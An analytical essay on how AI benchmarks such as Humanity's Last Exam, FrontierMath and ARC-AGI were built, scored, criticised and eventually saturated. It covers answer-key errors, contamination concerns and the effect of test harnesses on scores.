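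Phan and colleagues announced 3,000 questions in January 2025. The organisers then paid the public to report errors until 21 March. They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. According to Scale AI, they replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April. Mathematics makes up 41% of it, and biology, medicine and chemistry together make up 18%.

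### What the filter does to a score

GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. All four models had been used in choosing the questions, which partly explains their low scores.

Suppose a model takes 1,000 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering each of the first 500 correctly and a 10% chance on each of the rest, so it scores about 50%. The organisers then discard every question it got right. About 50 of the easy questions survive, because the model happened to slip on them, along with 450 of the hard ones. If the same model takes the surviving 500 questions, it will get about 45 of each kind right, or 18%. In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, its expected score after filtering is

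average of p(1 − p) ÷ average of (1 − p).

The model's score has fallen from 50% to 18% although its ability hasn't changed. An equally good model that makes unrelated mistakes would still score 50% on the filtered test, so it would look like a breakthrough.

The filter can't explain most of the low scores on Humanity's Last Exam, however, because models that weren't used to filter the questions also did badly. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images. Claude 4 Sonnet, released four months after the exam, scored 7.8%. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so the filter may have lowered these scores a little too, but most of the questions were probably too hard for any model of the time.

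Filtering also tends to select flawed questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models never matched it. All 2,100 would have passed, making up 16% of the 13,000 questions that did. The true figures are unknown, and contributors often tried several versions of one question. But any filter that rejects four-fifths of sound questions and almost no flawed ones will greatly increase the share of flawed ones.

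Only the human reviewers could have caught these errors, and the organisers didn't expect them to check every solution in full. Reviewers mainly judged whether a question followed the guidelines.

### The forecast and the word "final"

Phan and colleagues called the exam the final benchmark of its kind, but they also thought models could plausibly exceed 50% on it by the end of 2025. Such a quick rise fits their use of "final", but not the idea of a landmark that takes years to reach.

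Developers soon began to report scores both with and without tools. Tools usually let a model search the web and run code. Without them, it has to rely on what it learned in training.

| Date | System | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | – |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | – | 26.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
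| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.6% | 50.0% |
| November 2026 | Leader on Scale AI's leaderboard | 54.8% | – |

The forecast of more than 50% was about right for systems with tools, as GPT-5.2 Pro reached 50% in December 2025. In July, xAI had reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model at once, but only on questions without images. Without tools, the best scores at the end of 2025 were around 40%, and no model on the makers' leaderboard had reached 50% by mid-2026. By 24 November, Scale AI listed one model at 54.8%, give or take 1.9 points, and the next at 46.5%. The forecast was therefore at least several months too early for models without tools. The *Nature* version of the paper, published four weeks after the deadline, left out the forecast.

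*Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticises Scale AI's leaderboard for excluding tools, and blames such gaps for widespread confusion about which system holds the record. But there are good reasons to keep runs with tools separate from runs without them. The questions and answers are public, so a system that can search the web may find the answer key unless the tester blocks those pages. A score with tools also depends on the search engine and the rest of the harness as well as the model.

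Runs without tools can be contaminated too, because models released since January 2025 may have been trained on the questions. Scores on the private test set could show whether this happened, but according to Scale AI's page, the makers don't report them. Memorised answers could explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it, because models also improved a lot on other tests over the same period.

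The claim that the exam would be the last of its kind has held up less well, because people have kept writing such tests, including Humanity's First Exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, includes a 3,000-question knowledge test and gives it more weight than any version of Humanity's Last Exam.

### Wrong answers in the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, used AI tools and human reviewers to check the exam's biology and chemistry answers against published literature. It concluded that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this artificial element,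 each lasting less than a thousandth of a second, and chemists expect it to be a solid at room temperature. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

The exam's makers replied in the *Nature* article. They had recruited students from leading American universities to work through two samples of 200 questions in full. Organisers, auditors and the questions' authors then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After the first sample, the makers removed or revised similar questions throughout the exam. From the second, they estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. In a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%. It would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question.

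They argued that one reviewer often isn't enough, because someone else may know of a decades-old paper that settles the question. Some questions also draw on contributors' own unpublished experiments, which outsiders can't look up. Others ask only for the most plausible of the listed options, but some critics had looked for evidence that an answer was right in general.

The first argument is good and explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The second is a weaker defence of the exam, because if only the person who wrote a question can confirm the answer, readers can learn very little from a model's disagreement with the key. Letting question writers defend their own questions may also have lowered the 15.4% estimate, and even that figure would put the ceiling at around 85%.

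Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. Outside specialists examined each question, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. The team certified 1,811 questions, 668 of them unchanged. The specialists repaired the other 1,143, though in some only the worked solution was wrong, which doesn't affect scores. The team classified the rest as uncertain, often because they lacked the expertise or sources to decide.

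One corrected question shows how a doubtful answer can survive adversarial filtering. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them, which speeds up text generation. The question was how often the larger model would accept proposals if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because graphics processors do the two calculations slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, as the theory implies. An engineer could defend the original answer, but under it a model lost the point for giving the textbook answer.

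| Model | Original exam | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. No model overtook another. As with the rebuilt ImageNet, the errors distorted the models' scores much more than their ranking. Qwen3-Max gained less than most of its rivals, so there is no sign that Alibaba favoured its own model. A more serious concern is that the auditors used models' answers to help find errors and suggest repairs. They may therefore have focused on questions where models disagreed with the answer key and missed those where the models and the key gave the same wrong answer.

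Faulty answer keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. The exam's makers ask each model how sure it is of every answer, then measure the typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. At launch this calibration error was above 70 points for every model, and the makers treated it as strong evidence that models confidently make things up. After Zhai and colleagues repaired some of the questions, GPT-5.2's error on them fell from 63 to 28. The launch models were probably overconfident, but some of their measured error came from the faulty key.

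### Do human experts score 90%?

Articles about Humanity's Last Exam often say that human experts score about 90% on it. That figure doesn't appear to come from any measurement. Neither the *Nature* article nor Scale AI's page reports a human score.

It may have come from MMLU, whose estimate for experts was 89.8% and whose lead author also helped run the newer exam, or from a misreading of the audits. If experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers, they accept about 85%, but accepting an answer after discussing it with the author is much easier than producing it in an exam.

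The claim is also vague, since a specialist might score 90% on questions in their own field but not on the whole exam. Measuring scores within each field would require a panel of experts in each subject who hadn't seen the questions. The students in the two audits attempted 400 questions in full, so their first answers could have provided a rough human baseline.

### A cleaner, smaller exam

The makers promised in the *Nature* article to keep correcting the exam in a version called HLE-Rolling, which researchers could move to as scores neared the maximum. Scale AI says the version of 17 September 2026 includes a year of corrections and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private pool. The corrections should raise scores and the harder questions should lower them, so a change in a model's score between versions is hard to interpret.

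On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of several benchmarks. It now lists the original exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and models take it once, without tools.

| Model | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
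|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

The four-point gap between these two models is barely larger than chance could explain on a test of 1,000 questions. All of it comes from the knowledge half. Reasoning for longer sometimes lets a model work out an answer, but it doesn't help much when the question depends on an obscure fact the model never learned. Access to a search engine would probably narrow the difference between the halves.

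## What happened to the hard mathematics tests?

Mathematics is the largest subject in Humanity's Last Exam, and language models were obviously weak at it for a long time. It suits hard tests because a program can check a numerical answer exactly and one wrong step usually ruins a long calculation.

### Competition problems

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Of these, 5,000 were for testing and the rest, with worked solutions, were for training. One of the simpler problems is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones (the answer is seven). The model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a program compares it with the answer key.

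The score at launch was 6.9%. Six university students had an hour to try 20 of the problems without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that building larger models would not be enough to solve MATH. The largest GPT-2 model they tested was fifteen times the size of the smallest but scored only 6.9%, compared with 5.4%, a gain of about 1.3 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. At this rate, a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, so they called for new algorithms.

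Fifteen months later, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH with 540 billion parameters, about 10²³ times fewer than the estimate. Google made Minerva by training an existing language model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva attempted each problem many times, writing out its working, and the software took the most common answer. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 94.8% on a sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set, and the benchmark was close to saturated.

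Hendrycks and colleagues were partly right, because increasing model size was not enough on its own. But their estimate extrapolated across 26 factors of ten in model size from data that covered barely one, and every score in that data was near zero. They had also found that models did worse when they wrote out their working first. Later research found that this mostly helps large models, so they could hardly have predicted the benefit from a trend measured on small ones.

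### Gold at the Olympiad

MATH checks only final answers, but contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, must write full proofs. They get four and a half hours for three problems on each of two days, and judges mark each proof out of seven.

In 2019 a group of researchers announced the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The AI would receive each problem in the formal language Lean and return a proof that Lean could check, in the time human contestants get. Its developers had to release it publicly before the Olympiad began. In 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets launched the AIMO Prize, with $5 million for the first AI to reach gold-medal standard and another $5 million for progress along the way. Entrants had to produce ordinary written proofs and, as in the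 Grand Challenge, share their models publicly.

| | Form of the proofs | Who checks them | Open model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean | Computer | Required |
| AIMO grand prize | Ordinary mathematical writing | Expert panel | Required |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 (silver standard) | Formal languages | Computer, then expert markers | No |
| OpenAI, 2025 (gold standard) | Ordinary mathematical writing | Three former medallists recruited by OpenAI | No |
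| Google DeepMind, 2025 (gold standard) | Ordinary mathematical writing | The IMO's own markers | No |

DeepMind's 2024 systems came fairly close to the Grand Challenge's format, but people had to translate the problems, and some proofs took up to three days. The systems finished one point short of gold. In July 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind each announced a language model that had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 of 42 points. Edwards (2025) notes in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that fewer than 9% of contestants reach this standard. He adds that the organisers had asked companies to wait until 28 July to share results. OpenAI's Noam Brown called the result "a milestone that many considered years away", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*.

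Neither result met the terms of either challenge, because both companies kept their models private. The Grand Challenge was also based on the assumption that an AI would need a formal language to produce proofs anyone could trust, but the winning models did not use one. Entries in the AIMO Prize's open contests were well behind. These contests limited computing power and required whole-number answers rather than proofs, and the best entry in the 2025 round solved 34 of 50 problems. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model and reported that it could also solve five of the 2025 Olympiad's problems, though the solutions were public by then.

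Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the medals were less informative than they looked. The five solved problems rated between 5 and 25 on a difficulty scale used by Olympiad coaches. In May, DeepMind's model had already solved an American Olympiad problem rated 30. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was much harder. This is a good reason not to treat July 2025 as a sudden jump, but as the article concedes, the earlier result may have deserved more attention.

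### Problems for professionals

FrontierMath was meant to be much harder than either kind of competition. Epoch AI worked with more than 60 mathematicians to write hundreds of new, unpublished problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). Each answer is a large whole number or another mathematical object that a program can compare with the answer key. Reviewers checked that a solver who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

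At the launch in November 2024, Epoch AI tested six leading models, which could write and run code as they worked. None solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said the problems would probably "resist AIs for several years at least". He doubted that anyone but a specialist could solve them in the near term, except perhaps a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, said he had "no idea how to solve" the problems outside his own area.

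Both had looked at research-level problems, which were only part of the benchmark. Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers. In the late November 2024 version, 25% of the problems were in Tier 1 (roughly undergraduate level), 50% in Tier 2 (graduate level) and 25% in Tier 3 (early research). Tier 4, a separate set of 50 harder research problems, followed in July 2025.

### A sample problem in outline

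*Sample Problems in FrontierMath* reprints one of the few published problems, "Testing Artin's primitive root conjecture". It concerns the order of a number modulo a prime p, which is the smallest positive power to which the number can be raised to leave remainder 1 when divided by p. For p = 7, the powers of 2 leave remainders 2, 4, 1, so 2 has order 3. The powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so 3 has order 6. In effect, the problem is to find, to six decimal places, the share of all primes for which the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3.

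Both orders always divide p − 1, so a solver can compare them one prime factor at a time. If 2 and 3 behaved like numbers picked at random, the chance that their orders contained different powers of a prime q would be

2q / (q³ − 1),

or 3/13 for q = 3 and 5/62 for q = 5. The orders are equal only if they agree at every q. Multiplying the chances of agreement over all primes gives about 0.273. By symmetry, 2 would have the larger order in half of the remaining cases, a share of about 0.363.

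This is wrong in the third decimal place, because 2 and 3 don't behave quite like random numbers. For primes p greater than 3, 2 is a square modulo p exactly when p leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and 3 is a square exactly when p leaves remainder 1 or 11 on division by 12. Being a square limits how many factors of 2 a number's order can have. The rule for 3 also links those factors to whether 3 divides p − 1, so the solver can no longer treat the prime factors separately, and the symmetry between 2 and 3 fails too. The solver has to split the primes into cases, work out the probabilities in each, and have a computer add up every combination in which 2 has the larger order. The share is 0.367707…, so the required answer is 367707.

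Brute force isn't enough, because checking all 50 million or so primes below a billion would probably give only the first three or four decimals correctly. A solver who knows the theory but misses the link between the factors gets no credit.

### How well do people do?

Epoch AI tried to measure a human baseline in a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About forty strong students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could search the internet but not use AI. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the teams solved 19% of the problems on average, and that 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a fairly small model, solved 22%, usually spending 5 to 20 minutes on a problem.

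The contest had a larger share of Tier 3 problems than the full benchmark. After adjusting for this, Epoch AI put the human baseline between 30% and 50%. But by the same adjustment, o4-mini should have scored 37% on the full benchmark, and it scored 19%. If the adjustment inflated the human scores as much, the baseline would be closer to 15–27%. AI systems passed the lower range during 2025 and the top of the higher one around March 2026, so it is unclear exactly when they overtook these teams. A panel of specialists with a week for each problem would presumably have done much better.

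### The scores

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, tested by OpenAI | 25% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| End of 2025 | Best scores | 40% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| September 2026 (version 2) | Best scores | 94% | 98% |

The 94% comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

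OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after FrontierMath's launch. An employee of the European AI Office, who wrote *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, was "really freaked out" and asked Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's main developer, about the announcement. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO". But when researchers at ETH Zurich later had judges mark the released version of o3 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it got about 7 points out of 42. The released version also scored roughly 10% when Epoch AI tested it on FrontierMath. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems. Even so, much of the alarm came from treating a score on a mixed set of short-answer problems as a score on research mathematics.

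Later models solved the research problems, though not always in the way the problems' writers intended. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two problems by Jay Pantone that GPT-5.2 Pro solved with valid but unintended numerical shortcuts. Joel Hass responded to a correct solution by suggesting a harder version of the problem, which the model also solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint.

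### Who had seen the answers?

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it didn't disclose that OpenAI had paid for it. It added an acknowledgement when OpenAI announced o3's score, but many of the mathematicians who had written problems still didn't know about the arrangement. After complaints in January 2025, Epoch AI gave a fuller account in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back.

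Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name it as the sponsor, and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch AI admitted that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and promised to disclose such arrangements in future. Its staff also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders couldn't verify this.

The held-out problems work as a private test set and so provide a partial check.

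| Model and problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 | 10 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 | 11 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, the models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had never seen, than on the rest. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on the held-out problems, but there were only 53 of them, so chance could easily explain the gap. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results and no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the two sets.

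In principle, the held-out Tier 4 problems could be easier than the others, which would hide some benefit from seeing the others. On the lower tiers, OpenAI also had the text of the held-out problems, so it could have prepared for their topics without knowing the answers. Rival companies' scores are more reassuring, because Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the problems and its Claude Fable 5 had still solved about 88% of Tier 4 by September 2026. The arrangement damaged trust in Epoch AI, but it seems to have had less effect on the scores.

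### Version 2

At launch, Epoch AI had a random sample of problems reviewed again and found errors in about one in 20. But in May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, together 42% of the original 350. This left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

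The errors also cast doubt on an earlier estimate of how many problems models could solve. In October 2025, Epoch AI pooled well over a hundred runs by various models and found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated that more attempts would not raise this above 70%. If about a third of the answer keys were wrong, that limit may have come largely from the keys rather than the models.

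In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4. The score excludes two of the 43 problems because they are public, so Astra solved 40 of the remaining 41.

| Model | Tier 4, version 2 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

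The corrections can't account for all of the rise since March. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 private problems in version 1. Even if it had failed all seven problems that Epoch AI later removed, and all twelve corrections had turned a wrong answer into a right one, it would have scored only 30 out of 41, or 73%. Astra therefore solved at least ten more problems than GPT-5.4 Pro, which was released six months earlier, and the gap was probably larger.

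henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that by 22 September Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. Tier 4 had lasted about fourteen months. Epoch AI had already begun testing models on problems that no mathematician has solved.

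## What happened to ARC-AGI?

Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath are hard because few people have the knowledge to answer their questions. ARC-AGI's puzzles, by contrast, require almost no knowledge. Most people can solve many of them within minutes, yet AI systems did badly on them for five years.

| Version | Released | Task | Early AI score | People's average | Threshold | When AI passed it |
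|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Grid puzzles | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | About 64% | 85% | December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Grid puzzles that combine several rules | Under 5% | About 60% | 85% | By June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | 0.5% | About 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | Human-level efficiency | September 2026, with retained reasoning |

### Intelligence as efficiency

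In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of practice. Deep Blue played superb chess but could not have learned draughts. For Chollet, intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The paper's formula is long, but comes down to roughly

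intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)].

Difficulty here means how much a task differs from what the system has already seen. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. By this definition, the faster learner is more intelligent.

Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure of intelligence for a real system, because he defined its terms using the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find those lengths. ARC-AGI is a practical substitute. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples, so memorising old puzzles should not help. The puzzles contain no words and rely on ideas that psychologists think people have from early childhood, such as counting,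 simple geometry and the fact that objects persist.

### One puzzle

A puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids, each up to 30 cells on a side. The solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new "before" grid.

Suppose the first "before" grid is black, with three grey shapes of two, four and seven cells. In the "after" grid, the seven-cell shape, which is also nearest the top, is red and the other two are blue. Perhaps the largest shape turns red, or the highest. In the second pair, the highest shape turns blue and the largest, near the bottom, turns red, so height is irrelevant. In the third, a straight line of six cells turns blue and a square block of nine turns red, although the line is longer, so the rule must depend on the number of cells. The test grid has five grey shapes, so the solver counts their cells and colours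 the largest red and the rest blue.

One wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. With ten colours, even a 10-by-10 grid has 10¹⁰⁰ possible answers, so guessing will almost certainly fail. People also make mistakes, and researchers at New York University found that online workers solved an average of 64% of the puzzles in one public set of 400.

### From 0% to 87.5%

The first public contest, held in 2020, drew 913 teams competing for $20,000. The winners scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. Language models did worse. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

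In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with over $1 million in prizes. To win the grand prize, a team had to score 85% on a private test set, using a system that ran offline on limited computing power, and publish its code. Nobody won the grand prize, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, according to the foundation that runs it (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of the improvement came from test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

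That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. OpenAI had trained it on the public training puzzles, which exist for that purpose. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase". The higher score passed the 85% threshold, but o3 could not win the prize because it was neither open nor cheap. ARC Prize promised in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) to keep the contest going until an efficient, open-source system reached 85%.

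### Did the puzzles lead researchers to test-time reasoning?

OpenAI's o3 worked through each puzzle at length before answering, an approach called test-time reasoning. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes its first benchmark as the only one at the time that showed exactly when leading AI systems began to reason about unfamiliar problems.

Four years of larger models raised scores on almost every exam but added only five points on ARC-AGI. Then o3 added about seventy. ARC-AGI showed the change very clearly, but other benchmarks showed it too. OpenAI's o1 had made large gains on MATH and GPQA three months earlier, and o3's score on FrontierMath jumped the same month as its ARC-AGI score.

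There is less evidence that ARC caused the change. The technical report itself traces reasoning models to the 2022 discovery that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps, and then to internal OpenAI projects called Q* and Strawberry. The press reported on Q* in November 2023, months before the first ARC Prize. OpenAI also had good reasons to want better reasoning for mathematics and programming, regardless of ARC.

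The prize probably had more influence on smaller groups. The foundation knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed priorities to work on the puzzles, and had heard from several large companies with internal projects. In 2025 four leading AI companies published ARC-AGI scores alongside their new models, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). These companies clearly cared about the score by then, but reasoning models already existed.

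### ARC-AGI-2 and the offline contest

ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but made the rules more complicated. A solver might have to apply several rules in order, or treat a shape as an instruction for changing other shapes. A typical puzzle took people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that at least two people solved. The average participant solved about 60% of the puzzles they tried, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 3%.

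Commercial models then improved quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

The technical report argues that these scores partly reflect practice. A company can have a model invent thousands of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. The foundation's evidence is that Gemini 3, given grids of numbers with no mention of colours, referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. This shows that Gemini had seen ARC material in training. The colour code is all over the web, so knowing it doesn't show how much the model had practised. The evidence also doesn't show how many points the model gained from practice. Chollet's definition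 of intelligence counts practice as experience, so a well-practised model needs a higher score to show the same intelligence.

Contestants in the ARC Prize practise too. The 2025 winners, from the chip company NVIDIA, trained a small model on artificial puzzles and scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives the contest's limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Entries run without internet access, so they can't send the puzzles to a commercial model.

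The foundation announced the 2026 results on 4 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and shared a $150,000 bonus. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) adds that Chen won the first ARC-AGI grand prize. ARC Prize had already promised that money to the top score in the contest's final year, whether or not it reached the target (*ARC-AGI-2 Competition*). Offline systems had come within about half a year of the leading commercial models, though they were tested on a different hidden set of puzzles.

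Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. This result supports Chollet's view that the puzzles require little general knowledge.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has several levels. An easy first level teaches the basics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter.

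The foundation built 135 games in its own studio. It published 25 as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for the contest. The private games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so that practice on the public ones should help less.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If this human baseline is *h* and the AI system needs *a* actions, a system no faster than the baseline scores

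(h / a)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 actions scores 25%. To save money, the foundation stops the attempt at 100 actions, where the score would be 4%. A system that beats the baseline gets a small bonus, but its score for the whole game can't exceed 100%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A system that completes two levels with twice as many actions as a human and then gets stuck scores 3/15 × 25%, or 5%.

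At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The scoring formula is harsh, but a model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, taking twice as many actions as people, would have scored about 1.7%. The models were therefore failing at the first levels, which were designed to teach them the game.

The launch paper contrasted these scores with people, who "can solve 100% of the environments". The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two completed every level. The 100% therefore means that some people could solve each game, though many participants did not. OpenAI later estimated from the official records that the average tester scored 48%. People were still far ahead in March by this fairer comparison.

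### One model, two scores

GPT-5.6 Sol raised the ARC-AGI-3 record to 7.8% on 9 July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 raised it to 30.2% on 24 July. Five days later, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of Sol's low score to the harness.

Models such as Sol reason privately before they reply. The foundation's harness recorded the moves and the notes in each reply but discarded the private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out much of the game again on each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, a method called compaction. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as much text.

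The foundation had a good reason to use a plain harness. In early tests, researchers built harnesses around a few of the public games. With one of these, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Much of the intelligence behind the high score came from the researchers who built the harness.

Retained reasoning is a different kind of help because it contains no hints about the games. Chollet accepted this in a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and costs. He admitted that this might make comparisons between companies less equal.

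When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, ARC Prize tested it with the standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" that retains reasoning and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of results.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
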